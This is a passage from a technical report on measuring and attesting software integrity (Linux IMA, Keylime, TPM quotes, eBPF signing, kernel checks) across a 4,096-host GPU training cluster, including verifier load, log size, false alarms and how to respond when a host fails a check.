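Shared caches are the most serious objection, because a host that loads a kernel from a shared cache didn't compile it. In a JAX job on several nodes, only process 0 writes to the cache, and in later runs every process reads from it. On the example cluster, with eight processes per host, 32,768 processes would rely on one host's compilation. Sharing is normal practice: NVIDIA's *JIT Compilation*, on its cuVS search library, suggests sharing the driver's cache over network or cloud storage, and SGLang's *torch compile cache* explains how to copy a PyTorch cache to other machines. NVIDIA's Megatron training library includes a patched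 Triton cache manager, *core.ssm.triton_cache_manager*, to prevent errors when many processes build the cache on file systems such as Lustre.

JAX's developers say that sharing a cache amounts to letting anyone who can write to its directory run code on your machine. When a cache is shared, measuring the compiler therefore gives grounds for trusting a host's compiled code only if every host and user with write access to the cache is also trustworthy.

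The argument holds up reasonably well if each host starts every job with an empty cache that no other user can write to, but each job must then recompile its code. In a demonstration in Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026), a server for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 112 seconds to start without a saved cache and about 62 seconds with one. If a training job lost the same 50 seconds, 4,096 hosts would lose about 57 host-hours in total per start. That hardly matters in a three-week run, which uses about two million host-hours, but it matters much more on hosts where researchers start dozens of short experiments a day.

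### Compiling in advance

The operator can also compile the kernels before the job and approve the results like any other software. To do this, the operator runs the job briefly on a build host with the same GPU model and adds the resulting cache to the container image. If the operator protects that image with dm-verity, the root hash covers every kernel in it. Any kernels the job compiles later go to the container's writable layer, where a read rule records their hashes. Those hashes are unlisted, so the operator can see which kernels the build missed.

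JAX can do this for a whole cluster from one machine. With the setting

    jax.config.update("jax_mock_gpu_topology", "4096x8x1")

a build host compiles for 4,096 imaginary nodes with eight processes each and one GPU per process. The computed results of such a rehearsal are probably wrong, because the other nodes don't exist, but the compiled programs are usable.

Setting CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1 stops the driver from compiling PTX embedded in ready-made libraries, so a kernel without a suitable cubin fails to load. This is a good test before a release, and on a long run it produces a visible error where the record would otherwise have an unnoticed gap. Programs that must compile PTX themselves can use the library described in NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs*, which lets them control their own cache.

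In a prototype by Red Hat engineers, an add-on to Triton's cache manager checks an RSA signature on a kernel's files before Triton loads them. When the engineers overwrote part of a signed file with random bytes, the next run stopped with an "Invalid signature" error. The add-on can't sign kernels as Triton compiles them, so someone has to build, test and sign the cache in separate steps. A different component loads the files after the check, so they could change in the short interval between. The engineers say the add-on is of limited use inside PyTorch, because PyTorch uses its own cache after the first call and bypasses the check. On the example node, the root hash is the better protection.

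Their other tool packs a cache into a signed container image, which a host can verify before unpacking it. A host without a matching image can still compile its own kernels, whereas a strictly precompiled job would fail. This helps a company that serves models on mixed hardware, but it is less useful on 4,096 identical hosts, where the operator would want to know about an unexpected compilation.

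This approach is harder to use with research code, because a change to the model can change its kernels. At 40 merges a day, that would mean 40 builds on a GPU. Caches can also grow very large. In *What is accumulating in /tmp/torchinductor_{USER}/triton?*, a question on PyTorch's forum, a user reported that a training run had crashed after hundreds of gigabytes built up in the Triton cache. Red Hat estimates that storing only the binaries, without the intermediate files, saves up to 77% of the space.

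### Files in memory-backed file systems

The tcb policy excludes tmpfs, the in-memory file system. This also excludes files that a program creates without a path, because the kernel keeps them on an internal tmpfs.

Roberto Sassu explained why tmpfs is excluded in his 2025 exchange with Wang. The other excluded file systems, such as proc, hold content that the kernel controls, but a tmpfs starts out empty and the running system fills it. He therefore saw tmpfs as a matter of run-time rather than load-time integrity.

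I think the compiler argument also applies to a temporary file on tmpfs that a known program generates from known inputs. The file is as trustworthy as the program, so if IMA measured the program, the log already has the relevant evidence. The argument fails when the program received the file from somewhere else. If an approved download tool saves a library to tmpfs and Python loads it, the log has an entry for the tool but not for the library. IMA would have recorded the library if Python had loaded it from disk.

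Measuring everything on tmpfs would be a mistake on a training node, because PyTorch's data-loading processes pass batches of training data to each other through memory-backed files. An operator can limit measurement to files that run:

    measure func=BPRM_CHECK fsmagic=0x1021994
    measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC fsmagic=0x1021994
    dont_measure fsmagic=0x1021994

These lines have to come before any other rule that excludes tmpfs. With them, IMA records programs and libraries, including Triton's stubs, but not cached cubins, which the job only reads. The operator can move PyTorch's cache to a disk by setting TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR.

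Many hosts don't need to run programs from memory. Operators can block this by mounting each tmpfs with the noexec option and setting vm.memfd_noexec to 2, which makes the kernel refuse to create pathless files that could be executable. Either setting can break software that builds libraries as it runs, so operators should test both with a real job.

### Processor code from JIT compilers

Some of the libraries PyTorch uses for CPU arithmetic generate instructions at run time for the exact processor model they detect. They request memory from the kernel, write the instructions there and make the memory executable. No file backs this memory, and none of the IMA hooks in the Linux kernel documentation covers it.

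The log does contain the library, and that entry is better evidence here than for GPU kernels because these compilers normally keep no cache on disk. The process that runs the code also generates it, and the code disappears when the process exits. If the library and its inputs have approved hashes, the remaining doubt is whether something else in the process altered the code in memory.

A debugger, or an intruder with the same rights, can do that from outside the process. IMA records the debugger's program file but not the changes the debugger makes. Setting kernel.yama.ptrace_scope to 3 stops all processes from attaching to others this way until the next reboot. Hosts reserved for long runs can usually do without debuggers.

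### eBPF programs

A privileged process submits an eBPF program through a system call. The kernel checks the program, usually compiles it to machine code, and attaches it to an event such as a network packet or a system call. The operator can rarely turn eBPF off, because container networking often depends on it, as do the behavioural sensors that Spina and colleagues recommend.

IMA has no hook for this system call, but its log contains the tool that loaded the program. If the tool read the program from a separate file as root, the tcb policy records that file too, but the log doesn't mark it as code that entered the kernel. If the tool generated the program in memory or fetched it over the network, the log has no record of the program. An operator can ask the kernel for a list of loaded programs with a short hash of each and compare it with the expected set. Unlike the IMA log, this list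 can't be checked against a TPM register.

More recently, kpsingh (2025) posted patches, *Signed BPF programs*, that make the kernel verify a signature when it loads an eBPF program. For larger programs, which depend on data structures called maps, the kernel verifies the signature of a small loader, which then checks the rest against a hash it contains.

Other developers wanted the kernel to verify the maps itself. *Reintroduce Hornet LSM*, a patch series from April 2026, argues that the kernel could then finish the check before deciding whether to allow a program, and that its audit record would reflect the verified state. According to the *Hornet* page in the Linux kernel documentation, the module would give each program a result, such as "unsigned" or "bad signature", and leave blocking to other security modules. It would not protect against attacks after loading.

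Linus Torvalds refused to merge Hornet in June 2026, writing "I'm not ever going to pull it" (quoted in Moore, 2026, *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*). When Moore asked why the eBPF developers should be able to veto code outside their own part of the kernel, Torvalds replied in the same thread that he wasn't competent to choose between the two models and had to go by the maintainers' opinions (Torvalds, 2026).

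Either scheme would have the same limit for attestation as IMA's appraisal function, because a local check gives a remote verifier no information. Shirudo, an eBPF security platform, may avoid this limit. Cisco and OpenAI introduced it in November 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026). *shirudo*, by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, lists the platform's intended properties, which include signature checks on every operation and a TPM-backed chain that keeps a history of them. A verifier could use this history much as it uses the IMA log.

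The platform's main purpose is to block newly found kernel flaws between reboots. The slides cite a company that reboots its edge servers on a four-week cycle and took 26 to 30 hours to block one flaw across its fleet with eBPF. Operators of training clusters also avoid reboots, so they have the same reason to patch this way. A growing part of the kernel's behaviour would then come from code that IMA doesn't record.

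### Restricting what can run

Two features of Linux reduce the amount of unmeasured code by refusing it.

Kernel lockdown limits what even an administrator can do to the running kernel. An operator turns it on with lockdown=integrity on the kernel's command line, so a verifier can check PCR 8 to confirm that the option was present at boot. The kernel then blocks unsigned modules and direct writes to its memory, among other things. The GPU driver's module must therefore be signed with a key the kernel trusts. Lockdown doesn't protect against an intruder who exploits a kernel bug.

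Integrity Policy Enforcement, or IPE, decides whether a file may run by checking where it came from. For the example node, a policy could allow only the initial ramdisk and two images with known root hashes:

    policy_name=train_node policy_version=1.0.0
    DEFAULT action=ALLOW
    DEFAULT op=EXECUTE action=DENY
    op=EXECUTE boot_verified=TRUE action=ALLOW
    op=EXECUTE dmverity_roothash=sha256:4c1e... action=ALLOW
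    op=EXECUTE dmverity_roothash=sha256:a90b... action=ALLOW

This blocks programs and libraries on tmpfs, in home directories and in writable container layers. The operator should test whether IPE recognises the second root hash when the container accesses its files through overlayfs.

IPE can't verify JIT-compiled code in memory that has no file behind it, so it applies the policy's default for execution. If the default is DENY, a library that generates processor code fails, and so does Triton's stub unless it is in an approved image. If the default is ALLOW, the policy restricts only the code its rules cover. IPE doesn't block cached GPU kernels under either default, because the host treats them as data. IPE therefore suits the hosts' own services and any training job whose libraries work without generating code. The operator can only identify those jobs by testing them.

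### Checking the kernel's memory

All these measures depend on an intact kernel, and IMA doesn't look at the kernel's memory after boot. Spina and colleagues propose separate checks, repeated as often as their behavioural monitoring:

| Check | Compared with | What it detects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the system call table | The value at boot | System calls redirected to other code |
| Hash of the interrupt table | The value at boot | Changed interrupt handlers |
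| List of loaded modules | An approved list | Unexpected modules |
| Structure of kernel memory | Rules about how valid data fits together | Hidden processes and other advanced tampering |

The system call table holds the addresses of the functions that handle programs' requests. Linux normally loads at a different random address on each boot, which changes those addresses, so the 4,096 hosts can't share one reference hash. Each host can instead record its own hash at boot, but if someone altered the table before that first reading, the altered table's hash would become the reference.

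Linux has built-in ways to attach a handler to kernel functions while they run, named kprobes, ftrace and tracepoints. Engineers use them for debugging and performance analysis, but an attacker with enough privilege can use them to change the kernel's behaviour without altering the system call table, the interrupt table or the module list. The draft acknowledges that simpler checks miss such changes. To detect them, a monitor has to list the active hooks and compare them with an expected set, and the draft requires systems that don't do so to disclose the gap.

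Some hooks are expected on a training node because eBPF sensors attach through these same mechanisms. Any update to the monitoring software can change which hooks are expected, so the operator has to treat the list of approved hooks as part of each release and generate it from the build.

Anyone who controls the kernel can also subvert a monitor that runs inside it. Mao and Chang survey designs that move the monitor out of the kernel, mostly on ARM processors, where a protected mode called TrustZone can inspect Linux from outside. One of these, from Samsung, periodically checks the kernel on Android phones. Mao and Chang's own system, built on a Raspberry Pi, also repeatedly measures the software inside the protected mode, which they note attackers have compromised too. The nearest equivalent on a server is the privileged level of a confidential virtual machine, where Narayanan and colleagues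 put their virtual TPM. Spina and colleagues allow a service at that level to assess the evidence, but a cluster that runs Linux directly on its hosts has no such level.

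## Checking thousands of hosts

Checking the example node once takes a few seconds. The operator has to repeat the check on the cluster's 4,096 hosts for three weeks, and decide what to do when one host fails it while the other 4,095 depend on that host.

### The load on the verifier

If the verifier checks each of 4,096 hosts once a minute, it carries out about 68 checks per second. The configuration page of Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* gives the verifier's default interval as 2 seconds, which would mean 2,048 checks per second if a check took no time.

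In practice the TPM limits the rate, because the verifier waits for the interval after each check before it asks again. *TPM-Attest* measured 2.10 seconds for one quote on a desktop with a firmware TPM. A physical TPM in the tests of Keylime's 2016 prototype took 0.725 seconds. This table uses the slower figure, plus the 0.7 seconds that *TPM-Attest* measured for the network and the server:

| Wait between checks | Checks per second, 4,096 hosts | Share of time the TPM spends on quotes | Longest delay before the verifier has a new record |
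| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s (Keylime's default) | 850 | 44% | 5 s |
| 10 s | 320 | 16% | 13 s |
| 60 s | 65 | 3% | 63 s |
| 300 s | 14 | 1% | 303 s |

The third column is a reason to avoid the default on a training host. A TPM handles one command at a time, so IMA cannot extend PCR 10 while the TPM is producing a quote. A program that loads a new library during a quote has to wait, and a job loads thousands of libraries as it starts.

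Checking a quote takes the verifier little processor time. The 2016 prototype needed 4.64 milliseconds per quote, so 68 checks per second would occupy about a third of one processor core. The prototype's peak rate of 2,500 quotes per second was measured with test nodes that returned prepared quotes, so it reflects little of the work of reading logs.

### The size of the log

The binary layout of an IMA record, described earlier, gives its size. For an ima-ng record with a SHA-1 record digest, a SHA-256 file hash and an 80-character path, the fields add up to

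    4 + 20 + 4 + 6 + 4 + 44 + 85 = 167 bytes

The last two numbers are the sizes of the file hash and the path, each including its length field and terminator. Using SHA-256 for the record digest adds 12 bytes. A log of 100,000 records therefore takes about 17 MB, and collecting one from every host would transfer about 70 GB.

Keylime's agent sends more than that because, according to Red Hat's *Agent-driven attestation* (2026), it reads the text version of the log, which uses two characters for each byte of a hash. In that format the same record takes 204 bytes, and the first full collection comes to 84 GB. If the operator uses the ima-sig template and every file carries a 2048-bit RSA signature, a record takes about 740 bytes and the collection about 300 GB.

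Whether a host reaches 100,000 records depends on its policy. The desktop that *TPM-Attest* measured had about 8,000 records, and Red Hat mentions hundreds of thousands on long-running systems. The example node has 640 records after boot and gains about 6,000 more once a job starts under the read rule, or roughly 1.5 MB as text.

The verifier needs the full log only when it has no saved position for a host, for example after the operator re-enrols the host or loses the verifier's database. Collecting 84 GB would fill a 10 Gbit/s link for more than a minute, so the operator should spread the transfer over about an hour, at about 23 MB per second.

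After that, the agent sends only new records, tracking how many it has read and where it stopped in the file. On one machine, *TPM-Attest*, which also builds a hash tree over the log, took 12.20 seconds to read 8,000 records the first time and 0.18 seconds when it processed only the additions.

On a quiet host, the boot log is then the largest item. It doesn't change after boot, but the agent sends all of it whenever the verifier requests it. If the log is 50 KB, 68 checks per second add up to 3.4 MB per second, which a verifier can handle easily.

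The verifier has more work to do at the start of a job. If all 4,096 hosts load the same 6,000 files within a minute, it receives about 25 million records, or 410,000 per second. For each record, it has to recompute the digest, extend its running value, and look up the file. The operator should size the verifier for this peak, not the average load. The verifier also has to keep the parsed runtime policy in memory. A policy with 100,000 entries is about 15 MB of text, so parsing it again for every check would mean reading about 1 GB per second.

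### What published tests have measured

Published tests that state their size are much smaller than the example cluster:

| Year | Test | Scale | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Keylime's prototype | About 500 simulated nodes | Up to 2,500 quotes per second |
| 2019 | Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues | 16 servers | Violation detected in under 1 second |
| 2025 | Bin Emran and colleagues | 3 servers | Processor use rose by less than 0.05 percentage points |
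| 2026 | *TPM-Attest* | 1 desktop | 15.0 seconds for a first check, 2.98 for a repeat |

The 16 servers in the 2019 test had no hardware TPMs, so Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues emulated the chips in software and added delays they had measured on another server. They found that IMA did not noticeably slow a kernel compilation. This is good evidence that hashing on the processor adds little delay, but weaker evidence that waiting for a real TPM would also add little.

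In their test of starting many servers together, the time to set up a server stayed nearly flat up to eight at once and then rose sharply at 16, partly because the prototype attested new servers one at a time. At roughly 45 seconds per server, attesting 4,096 hosts this way after a monthly image update would take more than two days.

IBM has run Keylime on its cloud since 2021. Keylime's publication list, *Additional Reading*, includes reports of this deployment but not the number of machines. Keylime co-creator Schear told AFCEA, a US defence communications association, that the design had to support "thousands upon thousands of machines". That was a design goal, so a cluster operator should still test a verifier with simulated hosts before relying on it.

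### Dividing the hosts among verifiers

In the pull model, an operator can run several verifiers that share one database and assign each host to one of them. With four verifiers, each handles 1,024 hosts and performs about 17 checks per second.

The shared database is most useful when a verifier fails. It holds each host's policy, log position and last PCR value, so another verifier can take over the hosts without collecting their logs again. If each verifier had a private database, losing one would mean collecting up to 21 GB of logs again.

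Splitting the hosts also means that if one verifier stops, a quarter of the cluster goes unchecked, which is easy to overlook because none of those hosts fails a check. The alarm recommended earlier, on the age of each host's last successful check, catches this. The database needs the same protection as the verifiers, since anyone who can write to it can change a policy or a result.

### The push model

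The push model reverses the connection, so that each host contacts the verifier. The documentation has a second page titled Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation*, which describes the protocol. Together with Red Hat's account, it gives this sequence for the example node:

1. The agent registers its TPM keys and certificates with the registrar. The registrar checks the endorsement certificate against a store of trusted certificates, or asks a web service that the operator provides.
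2. The agent asks the verifier for a session and receives a random challenge. The reply looks the same whether or not the verifier knows the agent's identifier, so an outsider cannot use it to find out which hosts exist.
3. The TPM signs the challenge with the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and issues a token, which the agent attaches to its later requests.
4. The agent lists the hash algorithms, registers and logs that it can provide.
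5. The verifier chooses among them and sends a new random number and a deadline.
6. The agent obtains a quote containing that number and sends it with the boot log and the new IMA records.
7. The verifier replies "202 Accepted" at once, together with the number of seconds until the next attestation.
8. A background process checks the evidence and marks it as a pass or a failure. A failure carries one of two reasons, a broken evidence chain or a policy violation.

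The reply in step 7 means only that the evidence arrived. A monitoring tool that counts accepted requests would count a tampered host as healthy until step 8.

Each cycle takes two requests, so 4,096 hosts at 60-second intervals send about 137 requests per second. The verifier no longer has to poll hosts that may not answer, and it can spread the requests evenly over the minute by varying the waiting time in step 7. Red Hat also expects operators to put several verifiers behind a load balancer, but lists this as a future possibility.

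Red Hat's sample configuration limits each network address to 50 new sessions per minute. If 4,096 hosts reach the verifier through a single gateway that hides their addresses, authenticating them all would take at least 82 minutes. The operator should raise this limit before restarting the whole cluster.

The push model simplifies firewall rules because hosts need only outgoing access to the verifier and the registrar, whereas in the pull model every host accepts connections, by default on port 9002. The agent also opens the log files with administrator rights and then permanently drops those rights. The push model cannot deliver secrets or scripts to a host, so a cluster that uses Keylime's split keys at enrolment needs another way to distribute them.

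When the Keylime verifier only receives attestations, it uses a timer to detect hosts that stop sending them. The timer starts whenever an attestation arrives. If the timer runs out, the verifier refuses further attestations from that host until the host registers again or an administrator reactivates it. The timer defaults to 10 seconds, five times the verifier's quote interval, but the agent's default interval is 60 seconds. A host that followed both defaults would time out between two healthy attestations. Red Hat says the agent waits for the time given in the verifier's reply, while Keylime lists the agent's setting as the trigger, so the operator should set both intervals and test the result. A quote interval of 24 seconds gives a timer of 120 seconds, which suits hosts that report every minute.

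Keylime calls the push model experimental and warns that its interfaces may change, but Red Hat supports it in Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 10.2. Red Hat's *Rebase keylime agent to latest upstream version* updates the agent to version 0.2.9 for this purpose. Correia's *Disable push model (agent-driven attestation) for RHEL 9* removed the push agent from the RHEL 9 build because Red Hat did not yet support it there.

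An operator switching models needs a second verifier, because one verifier cannot run both. Hosts can then move to it in batches. The new verifier should run release 7.14.2 or later, which fixed the bug described earlier that made the "random" number constant.

### Moving old records out of the kernel

Linux 7.2 adds a way to remove IMA records from kernel memory without a reboot, which its developers call staging. *ima*, Roberto Sassu's patch series from June 2026, offers two methods:

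| | Export everything | Delete the first N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent does | Moves the whole log to a holding area, reads it, then confirms the deletion | Reads the log, then tells the kernel how many records to delete |
| What it suits | Periodic archiving | Deleting exactly the records that the verifier has checked |
| Can it also clear the table of known digests? | Yes | No |

Deleting the first N records helps with the timing problem described earlier, in which the log already contains records that the quote does not cover. The agent deletes the covered records and leaves the others for the next check.

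The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* requires the operator to save the exported parts of the log and join them, so that a verifier receives the log as if nobody had removed anything. In the earlier toy example, PCR 10 stands at 30 after three records with the digests 12, 45 and 78. If the agent exports the first two records and loses them, a new verifier can replay only the third. It starts from 00 and reaches 78 instead of 30, so the check fails. A verifier that had saved 81, the PCR value after the second record, could continue, but no other verifier could check the host until it rebooted.

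Staging also gives an intruder with administrator rights a supported way to delete records before the verifier collects them. The intruder cannot hide the deletion, because PCR 10 still includes the missing records, but the file names and hashes are lost. The verifier should therefore treat a gap in the records as a failure, and the agent should send exported records to storage outside the host. Staging is available only in kernels built with CONFIG_IMA_STAGING.

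Two programs that export records independently can also cause a gap. If both read the log and each sends the kernel a request to delete the first 500 records, the kernel deletes 1,000. An agent that stores its position in the file has a similar problem when another program shortens the log. Only one program on each host should therefore use staging.

Freeing 17 MB makes little difference on a training host with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Staging becomes useful if a read rule has recorded millions of data files, or if the log no longer fits in the memory reserved for passing it to a new kernel through kexec.

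It could also narrow the gap that Wang found, where the log gains no record when a host goes back to an outdated program. By default, the kernel keeps the digests of deleted records so that it can still recognise duplicates. The option ima_flush_htable, which the Linux kernel (2026) added in the same series, discards those digests too. If an operator exported the log each night with this option on, and a job later went back to an old version of PyTorch, the kernel would log the old files again when it next measured them.

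### Hashing large checkpoints

Log records are small, but an IMA rule that measures files read by the job's user makes the kernel hash each checkpoint before the job can load it. The kernel cannot split the hash of one file across several cores.

If a core hashes 2 GB per second, hashing a 100 GB file delays its reader by 50 seconds. If all 4,096 hosts open the same file, the storage servers must send 410 TB, which takes about seven minutes at 1 TB per second. The delay is much shorter if each host reads only its own part of a checkpoint. When a job splits an 8 TB checkpoint into 4,096 files, one per host, each host hashes 2 GB in about one second.

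Spina and colleagues avoid this delay by leaving weights out of IMA and relying on authenticated encryption, which they think offers equivalent assurance. They also recommend recording the digest produced by decryption as evidence and having the model's publisher sign a list of the weights and configuration files.

Authenticated encryption still processes every byte, but it saves time by checking the data as the job reads it, in pieces that several cores can handle at once, instead of in a separate pass beforehand.

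The claim of equivalence is convincing for a finished model loaded onto servers, but less so for a training run, because the hosts write the checkpoints and therefore hold the encryption key. A compromised host could encrypt a bad checkpoint, and an old checkpoint would still decrypt correctly. A training cluster therefore needs one more step, in which each host can hash its part of the checkpoint while writing it and send the hash to a service outside the cluster. The service signs the complete list of hashes with the step number, and each host compares its part with that list when the job resumes.

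### False alarms across the cluster

Suppose each host has a 0.1% chance per day of failing a check because of a legitimate change. For one host, that is a false alarm every three years or so. If the hosts fail independently, the chance of at least one false alarm on the cluster in a day is

    1 − (1 − 0.001)^4096 ≈ 0.98

The operator should expect about four false alarms a day, or 86 over a three-week run. For a 5% chance of any false alarm during the run, each host could have only one about every 1.7 million days, or 4,600 years.

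However, the hosts do not fail independently, because false alarms come mostly from software changes and the hosts receive the same software. If every false alarm came from a release that reached the hosts before the policy update, the same 0.1% average could mean one such release every 1,000 days, with all 4,096 hosts failing at once and no false alarms on the other 99.9% of days. A real cluster has both isolated and cluster-wide false alarms, such as those caused by an engineer's tracing tool on one host and by a policy entry missing for all hosts.

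When thousands of hosts report the same unlisted hash within minutes of a release, the likely explanation is a missing allowlist entry. However, an intruder who alters a library on shared storage produces the same pattern, so the operator still has to trace the file before approving its hash.

Frequent false alarms also make each alarm weaker evidence of an intrusion. Four alarms a day add up to about 1,500 a year. If the cluster suffers one intrusion in that time, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, and staff will learn to dismiss them. Each recurring cause of false alarms that the operator removes makes the remaining alarms more informative.

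### How long a change can go unnoticed

With a 60-second interval, the verifier has a new record within about 63 seconds of the file loading, and after about half that time on average. Spina and colleagues also use a default of 60 seconds, and they require operators to publish the interval alongside the results. Under their rules, a machine that sends no evidence for twice the interval, here 120 seconds, counts as failed and loses its access.

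On a large cluster, this rule needs an exception for faults in the checking system. If the verifier or its network link is down for three minutes, all 4,096 hosts appear unresponsive, and revoking their access would stop the job. The operator can suspend automatic revocation when most hosts stop responding at the same time, and have someone investigate immediately.

A shorter interval helps only if something acts on the result quickly. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to look at an alarm, detecting a failure in 5 seconds instead of 63 changes little. The interval matters more when the storage system blocks a failed host automatically, because an intruder on a host that reads from storage at 10 GB per second can copy 600 GB in a minute.

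Spina and colleagues also recommend on-demand checks, which an authorised system can request without waiting for the next scheduled check. On a training cluster, the natural times to request them are at the start of a job and after each checkpoint save.

### When one host of a running job fails

In synchronous training, each host computes adjustments to the model from its own share of the data, and at every step the hosts combine these adjustments and apply the same result. A host running altered code therefore affects the weights on all 4,096 hosts within one step, and removing that host later does not undo its contribution.

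Suppose the job needs 10 minutes to restart with a spare host and saves a checkpoint every hour. At four false alarms a day, the operator's options cost the following:

| Response | What the operator does | Cost at four false alarms a day | What remains if the alarm is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Lets the job continue and investigates | Staff time | The host keeps computing and reading storage |
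| Drain | Saves a checkpoint, replaces the host and resumes | 40 minutes, or 3% of the cluster's time | The host's effect on the weights |
| Stop | Ends the job at once and resumes from the last checkpoint | 160 minutes on average, or 11% | Any effect on that checkpoint |
| Distrust | Goes back to a checkpoint from before the host's last pass | More than stopping | Only what the log cannot record |

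For the last option, the operator has to know which checkpoints to trust. The operator can treat a checkpoint as provisional until every host has passed a check that began after the save finished. Suppose the 14:00 save finishes at 14:03, and one host passes a check at 14:01:40 but fails the next at 14:02:40. Its last pass came before the save finished, so the 14:00 checkpoint stays provisional and the operator goes back to the one from 13:00. With an on-demand check after every save, a good checkpoint becomes trusted within a few minutes. The job must keep the last trusted checkpoint until then.

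With this rule, letting the job continue during an investigation wastes less computation on average than stopping it. Suppose the investigation takes two hours and one alarm in 100 is genuine. Stopping the job for those two hours always wastes about 8,200 host-hours. If the job continues, the operator loses that time only when the alarm is genuine, for an average loss of 82 host-hours. This comparison doesn't account for theft. If the suspicious file could copy weights or data off the host, the operator should cut off the host first, even though that stops the job.

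The kind of failure can guide the choice. An unlisted file that comes from the distributor's repository justifies an alert. A file that nobody can explain justifies draining the host. A broken evidence chain calls for an immediate stop, unless the operator can quickly trace it to a known kernel or Keylime bug. The draft by Spina and colleagues allows this distinction, because it counts programs loaded after boot as runtime evidence, for which a verifier may choose the milder ALERT verdict.

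In the pull model, the verifier stops polling a host once it fails a check. If the job continues, the suspect host goes unchecked until the operator puts it back under monitoring.

How to cut off a host also depends on the cluster. Revoking its network key, as Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues did, works only if the hosts encrypt the traffic between them. In the same study, encryption slowed parallel scientific programs by between 18% and about 200%, with the largest slowdowns in the programs that communicated most. Training hosts exchange data at every step, so many operators will leave that traffic unencrypted. They would have to use the storage system and the scheduler to block a host that fails attestation.

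A drained host must reboot before it returns to service. Spina and colleagues treat every reboot as a new session that inherits no trust from the previous one, so the host must pass a complete check, starting with its boot evidence, before the scheduler gives it work.
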